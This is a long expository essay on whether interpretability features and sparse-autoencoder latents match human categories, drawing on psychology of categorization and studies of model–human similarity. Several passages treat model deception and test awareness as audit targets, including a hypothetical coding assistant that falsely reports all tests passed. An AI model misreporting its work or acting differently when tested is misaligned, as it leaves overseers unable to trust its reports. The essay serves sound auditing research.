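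Hampton doubted the procedure because each person answered all three questions about a story on the same page, and might have assumed that they called for different answers. He also noted that ratings of the creature's category were close to the midpoint, which could mean that people were divided or guessing. He and Zachary Estes ran new versions in which people could say that the creature had started as one kind and ended as another. When separate groups judged typicality and membership, the gap between the two disappeared. Most people said that a bird that had turned into an insect was now an insect, even though its offspring were birds. The gap returned only when the same people answered both questions together.

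In an earlier study, Hampton told participants about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Hampton acknowledges that some of the others may have believed a diet could change an animal's underlying nature. People's classifications can also be inconsistent in ways that a fixed theory would not easily explain. In one of his experiments, 80% of one group said tree houses were buildings, while everyone in another group said they were dwellings that are not buildings.

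His conclusion that Rips's gap remains unproven seems fair, but the theory view isn't refuted either. Hampton looked for reasons why membership in everyday categories sometimes departed from typicality, and found that whether something was "technically" a member mattered for animals but not for artefacts such as furniture. People seem to give more weight to a thing's underlying nature when they know a science of the subject exists.

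These findings describe what people do, and an auditor may have good reason to do otherwise. Hampton, in *Similarity and Categorization*, objects that Rips treats membership in all his studies as a hidden fact that people have to predict, whereas on a similarity account some cases are borderline. This is a fair criticism of the studies as tests of everyday concepts, but in an audit there often is a hidden fact, such as whether the model had information that its statement was false.

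Hampton also points out that it matters little whether students call the creature a zebra. When the answer matters, as with a £20 note, a diamond or a Van Gogh, people defer to experts, who may trace the note to the mint or the painting to the artist's studio. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. Whether a model deceived its users seems much more like the banknote question than the zebra question.

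### Categories made for a goal

Some categories have members that hardly resemble each other. Things to save from a fire, for example, might include a child, a passport, a cat and a box of photographs. Lawrence Barsalou called such groupings *ad hoc categories* because people put them together to serve a goal. The objection is that people can decide what belongs in these categories even though the members are so different, so the decision cannot depend on similarity.

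Saying that the members are alike in being worth saving only repeats the name of the category. Hampton accepts this, and limits his defence to stable concepts that have no explicit definition, whose members share many attributes without all having the same ones, and in which some members are clearer examples than others. Barsalou's results suggest that in ad hoc categories the likeness comes after the category. Bloch-Mullins reports that people rated pairs of members as more similar once they had seen the category's name.

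Several labels that matter for safety group passages by the goal they serve rather than by their similarity. Text that would help someone build a weapon could include a chemical procedure, a list of suppliers and advice on filling in a customs form. An auditor who started with the procedure and searched for similar passages would find more chemistry and miss the customs advice. To apply such a label, the auditor has to judge whether each passage would serve the goal.

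### What decides membership in audited concepts

None of these objections rules out similarity for every concept, but several rule it out for some, so it makes sense to ask separately for each label whether similarity should define the concept. One practical test is to take a doubtful case and ask what would settle it. Membership depends on resemblance if a closer comparison with clear cases would settle it, on a rule if a dictionary or a definition would, and on causal role if information about what produced the case or what it does would.

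| Label | What mainly decides membership | A lookalike that doesn't belong | A member that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | a rule | a passage in Catalan | French typed without accents |
| fear, as the theme of a passage | resemblance | a description of excitement | a man checking his front door for the fifth time |
| fear, as a state of the model | causal role | the model summarising a horror story | a calm refusal that such a state produced |
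| deception by the model | causal role | a false statement made in good faith | a true statement chosen to mislead |
| the model's knowing that it is being tested | causal role, and whether there is a test | a real request that reads like an exam question | a recognised test that reads like ordinary work |

In an example of Goodman's, two performances are of the same symphony if both comply with the score, however different they sound. Deciding whether a text is French is similar. French has no single score, and borrowed words and mixed passages leave some doubt, but vocabulary and grammar settle most cases. A test set can therefore include unusual French without anyone having to judge how French it seems.

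"Fear" needs two rows because the word can describe a passage or the model. As the theme of a passage, fear is a typical everyday concept, with clear cases, doubtful cases and no agreed definition, so human ratings and a wide spread of examples are appropriate. Saying that the model itself is afraid means that it has a state that plays something like the role of fear in animals. Threats would have to cause this state, and it would have to lead to something like avoidance. Some people would also require conscious experience. A collection of frightening passages cannot show that the model meets any of these conditions.

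Words alone are often not enough to identify deception. A coding assistant's report that every test has passed could be true, a mistake based on a faulty log, or a lie. The sentence is the same in each case, but the assistant came to produce it in a different way. So a feature's response to text that looks deceptive is not enough to show that the feature tracks deception.

A feature that represents deception as a subject could be strongly active when the model honestly summarises a crime novel, and inactive when the model misleads a user. Top-activating passages make this easy to overlook because they usually come from existing text, and the model isn't deceiving anyone while it processes them.

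Transcripts of the model's own deceptions are better evidence, but only if some transcripts look deceptive and aren't, or the reverse. Suppose that 50 of 100 transcripts are deceptive, and that a feature is active on exactly the 50 that look deceptive. If 45 transcripts are in both groups, the feature has an F1 of 0.90, even though it responds only to appearance. If only 25 are in both groups, its F1 falls to 0.50. An auditor could construct transcripts with misleading appearances as Rips's stories suggest, by keeping the appearance constant and changing the history. For example, the auditor could give the assistant a log in which every test passed or one in which two failed, and compare the feature's activity when the assistant writes the same favourable report.

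Knowing that one is being tested is an even harder case, because it depends partly on a fact outside the model. A model might mistake a real user's exam-like request for a test, but it cannot know that it is being tested when it isn't. A feature that is active on exam-like prompts may be responding only to their style. To get better evidence, an auditor could give the model otherwise identical prompts that say the task is or isn't a test, and record how its behavior differs. The auditor could then check whether changing the feature's strength has the same effect.

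Resemblance still plays some part in these cases, as Bloch-Mullins's account would suggest. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compared a model with a dog and a poker player, for instance, they were comparing the causes of behaviour. But an auditor making such a comparison needs evidence about causes from a source other than the feature under test. The two logs supply some, because the auditor knows what information the assistant received, but they don't establish that the assistant used that information or wrote the report to mislead.

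## How closely model similarity matches human similarity

When a case belongs to a concept because it resembles other cases, as with fear as the theme of a passage, it matters whether a model groups cases as people do. If it does, a feature that fits a label on a few dozen test cases will probably fit it on untested cases too. Researchers have compared models with people on everyday categories, emotion words and photographs. Some found almost as much agreement as there is among people and others found none, partly because their measures make different assumptions about similarity.

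### Four measures of agreement

*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. A researcher sorts the model's representations of words such as "robin", "hawk" and "chair" into as many clusters as there are human categories, and then calculates

AMI = (MI − E) ÷ (H − E)

MI is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category. E is the average mutual information for random clusters of the same sizes. H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is the mutual information they would have if they matched perfectly. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance-level match.

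AMI penalizes errors more heavily than the percentage of items grouped correctly does. Suppose people sort 20 items into ten birds and ten pieces of furniture, and the model's clusters match except that one bird and one chair are swapped. MI is then 0.53, H is 1 and E is 0.04, so AMI is only 0.51 even though 18 of the 20 items are in the right group. AMI also requires every item to belong to exactly one category, so a tomato has to be either a fruit or a vegetable. It doesn't account for relations between categories, so confusing chairs with tables lowers the score as much as confusing chairs with birds.

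To look inside a category, researchers compare the model's ordering of its members with people's typicality ratings. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, chicken and penguin, and a model puts the penguin first but keeps the other four in order, ρ is exactly 0, so a single bad mistake matters a lot in a small category. The model's ordering normally comes from each item's similarity to the category's name or to the average of its members. This assumes that typicality is closeness to a single point, as on the prototype account.

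In an *odd-one-out* test, people see three items and pick the one that fits least well, which also identifies the pair they find most alike. For a model, the researcher calculates the similarity of each pair and treats the item outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which the model and human choices agree, and random guessing would score one third. People don't have to rate similarity numerically, but each choice depends on the third item, as it did when Tversky asked people which country was most like Austria. Researchers usually average over many third items to get a general similarity score, which discards the effect of context.

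Finally, in *representational similarity analysis*, a researcher tabulates the similarity of every pair of items, once for people and once for the model, and correlates the two tables. The method usually gives each pair one number regardless of direction or context, so it can't represent the asymmetries that Tversky studied. Two systems can also produce similar tables for different reasons. If most animals in a set of photographs are furry and most other objects are smooth, a system that sorts by texture will produce much the same table as one that sorts by whether something is alive. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues blame the method for contradictory findings about how closely neural networks resemble primate vision.

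### Everyday categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Most of the models were *decoders*, which generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do. Others were *encoders* such as BERT, which are older and smaller and read a whole passage at once. For each word, the researchers took the *static embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. They also took the activations in every later layer while the model read the word in a short sentence such as "This is a robin."

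Every model's clusters matched the human categories better than chance. AMI at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55 across models. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed embedding, did about as well as the modern models.

Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine between the item's embedding and that of the category name, such as "robin" and "bird". These are some of their rank correlations for static embeddings:

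| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most decoders had correlations below 0.2. The 0.38 that Shani and colleagues highlight for BERT comes from the smallest of the three datasets, and BERT was not the best model on any of them. Correlations were generally lower at the layers that separated the categories best, where BERT's fell to −0.12 on the smallest dataset.

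Some details in the paper make these figures harder to interpret. Its main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but the highest value in the appendix's table of static scores is 0.29. That table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so its columns may be mislabelled. The captions of the typicality tables describe a different test, which measures similarity to the centre of a category's members instead of to its name.

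The correlations also seem to be calculated across each whole dataset instead of within categories. On the 48-item set, 0.30 counts as statistically significant and 0.28 does not, which is about where the threshold would fall for a correlation across all 48 items. Pooling categories can hide agreement within them. Suppose people's typicality ratings, from best example to worst, alternate between three birds and three vehicles, starting with a bird. A model orders the items within each category correctly, but its embedding of "vehicle" is closer to every vehicle than its embedding of "bird" is to any bird. All the vehicles then rank above all the birds, and ρ is only 0.20 despite a perfect order within both categories.

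Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress categories aggressively and lose nuances that people keep. They support this with a score that adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster to the spread of items within clusters. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the clustering algorithm chooses clusters to minimise spread in the model's embedding space, and the score measures spread in that same space. Human categories were therefore unlikely to score better, however similar the two sets of concepts were.

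The typicality result is better but still limited evidence of a difference. It shows that the cosine between two embeddings doesn't rank a category's members as people do. The model may still have information about typicality, since cosine combines everything an embedding encodes about a word, including its grammar and the topics it tends to appear with. Psychologists allow for this in people by estimating how much attention they give each feature, but an unweighted cosine makes no such adjustment.

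Shani and colleagues also did not compare people's ratings with the models' answers to questions about typicality. A model that ranks a robin above a penguin as an example of a bird must have used information about typicality somewhere in its computation, even if the cosine doesn't reflect it. The comparison left out the strongest models at the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their developers don't release the embeddings.

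This study therefore does not show that language models lack a human-like sense of typicality. But auditors use cosines and similar measures to decide which activations are alike, and the study gives them good reason not to assume that the nearest cases are the ones people would find most typical.

### Overlap between latents

Cosine similarity might be the wrong measure because it compares whole lists of activations, which are hard to interpret. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reran the comparison with sparse autoencoders. They treated the latents active on a word much as Tversky treated an object's attributes, and measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard overlap of their active latents. If latents correspond to human concepts, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does.

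Bolik and colleagues' main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents. The overlap measure recovered human categories no better than cosine did, and its best AMI was lower than the best for embeddings. They calculated typicality correlations separately for each category, which avoids the pooling problem, and most of the correlations fluctuated around zero. The rankings from latents agreed more closely with the model's cosine rankings than with people's rankings. The SAE therefore seems to have preserved part of the model's similarity structure without bringing it closer to people's.

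A weighted combination of latents might still do better. Jaccard overlap gives every active latent the same weight, however strongly it is active and whether it concerns feathers or punctuation. Tversky's predictions for vehicles improved when he accounted for how many people had mentioned each attribute, so a comparable weighting of latents would be worth trying.

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether latents combine as attributes should. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add some latents and leave those for "shovel" in place. They built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five compatible adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself each time. The *lost-latent rate* is

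(latents active on the noun alone but not with the adjectives) ÷ (latents active on the noun alone)

The lost-latent rate was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. For example, if "shovel" alone activates 50 latents and adding "yellow" replaces 15 of them with 15 others, the lost-latent rate is 30%, and the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of latents is 35/65, or 0.54.

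Bolik and colleagues assumed the human side of this comparison, relying on the intuition that a compatible adjective leaves the noun's meaning intact. That intuition seems safe for "yellow" and "shovel". The loss also isn't inevitable in SAEs, since sufficiently wide ones mostly kept the latents for each part when the parts appeared together in artificial data built by adding known directions.

Some of the lost information was still available elsewhere. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing of the phrase. Bolik and colleagues considered whether a more specific latent was replacing a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce this problem showed similar losses. They don't have a full explanation for the losses. For an auditor, the risk is that a latent may pass a test on bare nouns but be inactive on the same nouns in ordinary phrases.

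The overlap measure did better with broad topics. When Bolik and colleagues used a version of it to find neighbours for text snippets, one group was mostly reports about political meetings. People would also group those reports together, but this is little evidence of which report they would consider the best example.

### Emotion words

Emotion is one area where the agreement looks much closer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model to which they had access as Anthropic researchers. They built a direction, or vector, for each of 171 emotion words as follows:

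1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels the emotion, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion.
2. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect something other than emotion.

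The result is close to a difference-of-means probe, with the other emotions as non-members. Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors reflect its own use of words like "melancholy". The researchers checked that use by reading ten stories for each of 30 emotions.

The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from emotions such as fear to emotions such as joy. The second accounts for 15% and separates calm states from intense ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). For the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study, the first axis had a correlation of 0.81 with people's valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with their arousal ratings.

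These correlations are high, but they concern only two axes, which leave 59% of the variation among the vectors unexplained. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so agreement about valence and arousal does little to help decide whether to label a vector "afraid" or "angry". The clusters offer some evidence, because fear was close to anxiety, while anger was grouped with hostility and frustration. This fits intuition, but it is not a test against people's similarity ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry surprising and expect that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might produce something similar.

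Sofroniew and colleagues' tests on new text are more useful for validating the labels. In one, a user says they took a painkiller and feel great, and only the dose changes. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so it was responding to the danger and not just to frightening words. This doesn't mean that the model was afraid, because they found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and they found no persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant.

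They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71), and the reverse was true of "hostile" (−0.74). They then steered the model with each of 35 vectors while it read about half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had equal scores and one gained 212 points, the model would choose that one about 77% of the time.

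Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between the steering effect and the original association with preference was 0.85. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model groups emotions as people do, because both quantities come from the model rather than from human ratings. The vectors could change the model's behaviour even if it grouped emotions very strangely.

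The close agreement on arousal may also depend on which words the researchers tested. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors for three open models from text samples labelled with 27 emotions. They then fitted a valence axis and an arousal axis to the models' own ratings of the 27 emotion words. In Llama 3.1 8B, positions on the fitted axes correlated with those ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. When Sun and colleagues placed 44,728 English words on the axes and compared them with human ratings, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word doesn't provide. The drop is also a reason not to judge a fitted axis by the examples used to fit it.

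When Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to human ratings of the emotion words instead of the models' ratings, the valence axis barely moved and the arousal axis changed moderately. This suggests that the models' stated ratings are fairly close to people's, even for arousal, where the embedding positions of isolated words agree poorly with human ratings. The comparison is loose, because 27 emotion words are an easier test than a large part of the English dictionary. Still, it supports the suspicion that a model can give human-like answers even when its embeddings match human ratings poorly.

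### Photographs of objects

Unlike most of this work, studies of vision use large numbers of human similarity judgements and estimate how far people agree with each other. In the data for THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, 12,340 people made 4.70 million choices of the odd one out among three photographs, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024). Some triplets have no clear answer, so no model could match every choice. The data's creators collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the highest achievable accuracy is about 67%, a figure that *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) adopts. A model that scores 57% is therefore only about 10 percentage points below the limit.

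Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement between models and people depends on how fine the distinctions are. For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Some triplets contained objects from three broadly different categories, some contained objects from a single category, and some tested whether people and models put the boundary between categories in the same place. The table compares models before and after training on simulated human judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

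| Triplets | Original models | Retrained models | One person and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| three broadly different categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| within one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| category boundary | 70% to over 90% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can beat the human figure because the majority's choice is less erratic than any one person's. On broad comparisons, the weakest original model was barely better than guessing. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. For similar reasons, one image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits.

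Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose Google models that newer ones have since replaced. Both matched human similarity judgments about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Training on language as well as images was therefore not enough to close the gap in those models.

To build a "teacher" for the retraining, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept an existing vision model fixed and learned only a linear transformation of its representations, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. The teacher reached 61.7% on THINGS, against a limit of about 67%, so much of the information needed for human-like judgements must already have been in the original representations. The researchers then used millions of simulated judgements from the teacher to retrain other models. The retrained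 models were also better at recognising a new category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, so human similarity seems useful for more than matching human answers.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares the reasons behind human and model choices in the odd-one-out task. The researchers had an image network do the task as a participant would, then extracted the dimensions that best explained each set of choices. The human and model similarity tables had a correlation of 0.55, so each accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. People relied more on what objects are, and the network relied more on how they look. One of the network's dimensions, which at first seemed to represent animals, also covered cages and mesh. An auditor who had seen only the animals would probably have mislabeled it "animals", even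 though that label would have fit most of the strongest examples.

### Why agreement varies

In both text and images, models match human judgments best on which things belong together, and less well on how categories relate to each other or which members are most typical. Language models did well on broad categories and badly on fine distinctions, while vision models did worst on broad comparisons, but "broad" refers to different things in the two results. A model gets a high AMI if it groups birds with birds and furniture with furniture, even if it places birds closer to furniture than to fish. The broad triplets test how categories relate, such as whether birds are closer to fish or to furniture. AMI is more like the category-boundary triplets, on which vision models also did well.

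Training could explain some of this pattern. Training rewards an image classifier for telling a dog from a fish, but not for representing the two as more similar to each other than to a lorry. A language model is trained to predict the next word, which often depends on the mood of the passage but rarely on a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. This would explain why valence is so prominent in language models and typicality is not. It is only a hypothesis, but Shani and colleagues' results also suggest that the training task matters. In the few model families they could match for training data, encoders still agreed with human categories better than decoders did.

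The choice of weights matters at least as much. Cosine similarity on a model's unmodified representations tests whether the directions that are large in them are also the ones that matter to people. Fitting a transformation first sets a much easier standard, because it only tests whether any set of weights would reproduce human judgements. The fitted version is more relevant for an auditor building a probe for a human category, provided that it works on new cases. It is unsuitable for finding out what the model itself treats as similar, because the transformation imposes people's weights on the model's activations.

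Agreement also depends on which people provide the standard. The ratings that Shani and colleagues used date from the 1970s. When they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, the models still matched human typicality ratings poorly, but those ratings came from the original English-language studies. A Russian speaker might consider different fruits typical. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures, and that people's judgements contain contradictions which developers may not want to reproduce.

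An auditor therefore needs to measure agreement on the distinctions that the label depends on. For deception, the useful comparison is between a misleading truth and an honest one. Finding that a model's activations separate lies from recipes isn't enough, since a feature that responds to accusations or courtroom language could do that too. These studies of birds, emotion words and photographs don't show how a model would group misleading and honest truths.

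## How a feature can pass its tests and still miss the human category

A program can check the first letter of a word, unlike deception. So when a feature labelled "begins with b" fails, disagreement over the category can't explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues found that features rarely matched the letters, even when they passed some tests that looked reasonable.

### Two sets of inputs

In their framework, C is the human category and θ is the set of inputs on which a feature is active. If an auditor uses several latents together, θ contains only the inputs on which all of them are active. The two sets can match in three increasingly strict ways:

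- *Detection*: θ contains all of C, ignoring misses with zero probability. Recall is 1, but precision can be anything. A latent that is active on every input detects every category.
- *Separation*: within the data, θ contains all of C and nothing else, so precision and recall are both 1. If the match is imperfect, the error is the probability of a missed member plus the probability of a false alarm.
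- *Approximation*: the same error is at most some small number ε, but over the whole space of possible activations, including regions that the data never reach.

A latent might separate deceptive from honest customer-service transcripts and also be active on most tax law. Tests on the transcripts, which contain no tax law, would not reveal this, so a latent that passes them may still approximate the category badly. In experiments on image and review data, Zhang and colleagues found that the latents they selected excluded most artificial points unlike anything in the data. However, selecting latents to exclude such points better could increase errors on familiar data.

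### What one latent can separate, and what several can

In an SAE of the common design described earlier, a latent is active when w·x + b > 0, where x is the list of activations, w is a direction and b is a constant. The boundary is flat, as it is for a linear probe. The *convex hull* of a set, written Conv, is the smallest convex region that contains it. If D is the set of non-members, one latent can separate C from D if and only if

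Conv(C) ∩ closure of Conv(D) = ∅

In other words, the two hulls must not meet, because a latent active on two members is also active at every point between them, and a latent inactive on two non-members is inactive at every point between those. At a point in both hulls, the latent would have to be both active and inactive. (Taking the closure adds any missing points on the edge of a region, which makes no difference if D is finite.)

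With several latents, the condition is weaker:

Conv(C) ∩ closure of D = ∅

Now only the non-members themselves have to stay out of the members' hull, because each latent can exclude some of them and leave the rest to the others. Suppose the members are (2, 2) and (3, 2), and the non-members are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (2.5, 5). The non-members form a triangle around the members, so no single latent can separate them. Two latents can, if one computes x₂ − 1 and the other 4 − x₂:

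| Point | Member? | x₂ − 1 | 4 − x₂ | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | 1 | 2 | yes |
| (3, 2) | yes | 1 | 2 | yes |
| (0, 0) | no | −1 | 4 | no |
| (5, 0) | no | −1 | 4 | no |
| (2.5, 5) | no | 4 | −1 | no |

This stops working if (2.5, 2) is also a non-member, and adding more latents won't help. That point is halfway between the two members, so any latent active on both members is also active on it.

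The category of people who pay reduced bus fares could have this structure. Children and pensioners pay less than the people in between, so if a model represented age along a straight line, any latent active for both a ten-year-old and a seventy-year-old would also be active for a forty-year-old. Such cases should be rare if human concepts are convex, as Gärdenfors argued, and if the model's space preserves their shape. An auditor could also easily avoid the problem by counting an input as a member if *either* a latent for children or a latent for pensioners is active, whereas the theorem requires every latent to be active at once.

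Under these theorems, suitable latents could exist, but training may not produce them. With the common SAE design, 13 of 15 categories of photographs and restaurant-style reviews got their best F1 from several latents. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. For sentences from one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. In *Top-K* SAEs, which keep only the K strongest latents on each input, each latent's boundary also depends on the other latents, so its region need not be convex. For 12 of the 15 categories, a single Top-K latent gave the best score overall.

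### The first-letter study

For the letters, Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They took the 168,964 tokens in its vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. They put each token after two examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activations at layer 12. They ran these activations through 36 SAEs of different designs, widths and sparsity levels.

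For each letter and each SAE, the candidate was the latent active on the fewest tokens overall, among those active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. This is the most specific latent that still covers the letter. It counted as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it was active on began with the letter.

The chosen latent matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs. The most common result, in 55% of pairs, was a latent that covered almost the whole letter (median recall 0.97) but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, which implies a precision of about 0.36. Most of the other latents also covered a second letter or were active on more than half of all tokens. The match rate was also 5% when choosing the latent with the best F1 instead of the most specific one.

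A weaker but natural test, checking whether the latent for b also covers some other letter, would have given a much better impression. In 570 pairs (61%), the latent didn't cover another letter, but it had a precision of at least 0.7 in only 50 of those. In the rest, it picked up parts of many other letters without fully covering any of them.

The extra tokens followed a pattern. Latents were active on 25% to 90% of tokens with their letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept the SAEs learned as roughly "the letter near the start". But the latent for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", names from computer code where b begins the second word, and inactive on many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", apparently because the model encodes their first letter weakly. The researchers added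 the count of second-place letters after seeing their first results, so it would be worth repeating on another model.

A language model wrote a short rule for each latent after seeing 30 tokens that activated it and 30 that didn't. The rule for the latent for the letter b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. These scores measure how well the rule matches the latent, not how well the latent fits the letter. The gap between them shows that a description can do very well on new examples and still be a poor account of when the latent is active.

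Zhang and colleagues also ran a round-trip test on 1,628 human categories, including letters, two-letter beginnings and lists such as the days of the week. They mapped each category to its most specific latent, then mapped that latent back to the smallest human category that held at least 70% of the latent's tokens. Only 0.3% of all the categories, and 6% of the letters, mapped back to themselves. Over a third of the categories mapped back to a broader one, and none to a narrower one.

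The round trip is a severe test, since many categories had no suitable latent. Results were better in the other direction, where a language model described a latent in its own words and 46% of the descriptions led back to the same latent. But the language model could describe any set of tokens, whereas a human category could only be matched to the latents the SAE had.

The mismatches also follow a pattern that random error wouldn't produce. Every token that begins with "tw" begins with t, so the latent for "tw" should activate only on tokens that also activate the latent for t. In one SAE, the most specific latent for "tw" was the one for w, and only 6% of its tokens activated the latent for t. If the latents track letters near the start, "tw" belongs with w as much as with t. Across the SAEs, 27% of two-letter beginnings had a latent whose tokens neither fell within nor contained those of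 the latent for their first letter, compared with 1.4% for random groups of tokens of the same size.

A linear probe trained on the same activations identified a word's first letter 95.8% of the time. The model therefore has the information needed for the human category, but the SAEs' latents divide it up differently.

### How the choice of non-members changes the score

The rule for b did so much worse on the whole vocabulary mainly because the held-out sample contained a fixed number of tokens of each kind. In the vocabulary, tokens that don't activate the latent are far more common, so a rule that is too broad makes many more mistakes.

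A feature's score against a category can depend on how many non-members are in the test set. Suppose a test set has 100 members and 100 non-members, and a feature is active on 90 of the members and five of the non-members. Its precision is 90/95, or 0.95, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.92. If the test set instead has 2,000 non-members and the feature is active on the same 5% of them, it has 100 false positives. Precision falls to 90/190, or 0.47, and F1 falls to 0.62, although the feature hasn't changed.

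If r is the recall, f is the share of non-members that activate the feature and k is the number of non-members per member, then

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + fk)

For an average letter, the vocabulary has about 25 non-members for each member. With r at 0.90 and f at 0.05, F1 would be 0.57, close to the score of the rule for b, although the two situations aren't identical.

Some scores don't reflect this change. For example, balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on members and non-members, is 0.925 in both test sets above. Oikarinen and colleagues took artificial features that matched their labels perfectly and made the labels too broad. Almost every score fell when the category covered more than a tenth of the inputs, but accuracy and AUROC hardly fell for rarer categories. SAE latents are designed to activate rarely, so auditors are usually dealing with these rarer categories.

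Sampling can also make a good metric less likely to detect that a label is too broad. A common shortcut is to test a label on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly plus some random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues made labels too broad, the correlation between label and activation fell in 99.9% of cases if they computed it on all inputs, but in only 60% if they used 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

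The kind of non-member matters as well as the number. If a latent is active on bread recipes and its label is "food", the label will look right when tested on random passages, which will mostly be about politics or sport. Testing it on soup recipes would show that the label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds such cases by testing each description on random passages that don't activate the latent, and separately on passages that don't activate it but do activate another latent with a similar direction. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to think of the difficult cases in advance. It will still overlook difficult cases that activate no similar latent, so for a label like deception it seems better as a supplement to examples chosen by people.

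No single ratio of members to non-members is right for every audit. If an auditor reports recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and says how the non-members were chosen, readers can work out F1 for whatever ratio they expect.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* is one of two well-known problems with SAEs that can also make a latent miss members of a human category. Several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. For example, the smaller SAE might have one latent for words beginning with L, while the larger one has separate latents for capital L and lowercase l. If each of these fired on a different half of the category and on nothing else, each would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although together they would cover the whole category.

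*A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the first-letter task, detects splitting with a probe limited to a fixed number of latents. If allowing a second latent sharply raises F1, the concept is probably split between the two. In one example, F1 jumped for the letter L but not for N. An auditor could run the same check on any labelled category before blaming a single latent for its low recall.

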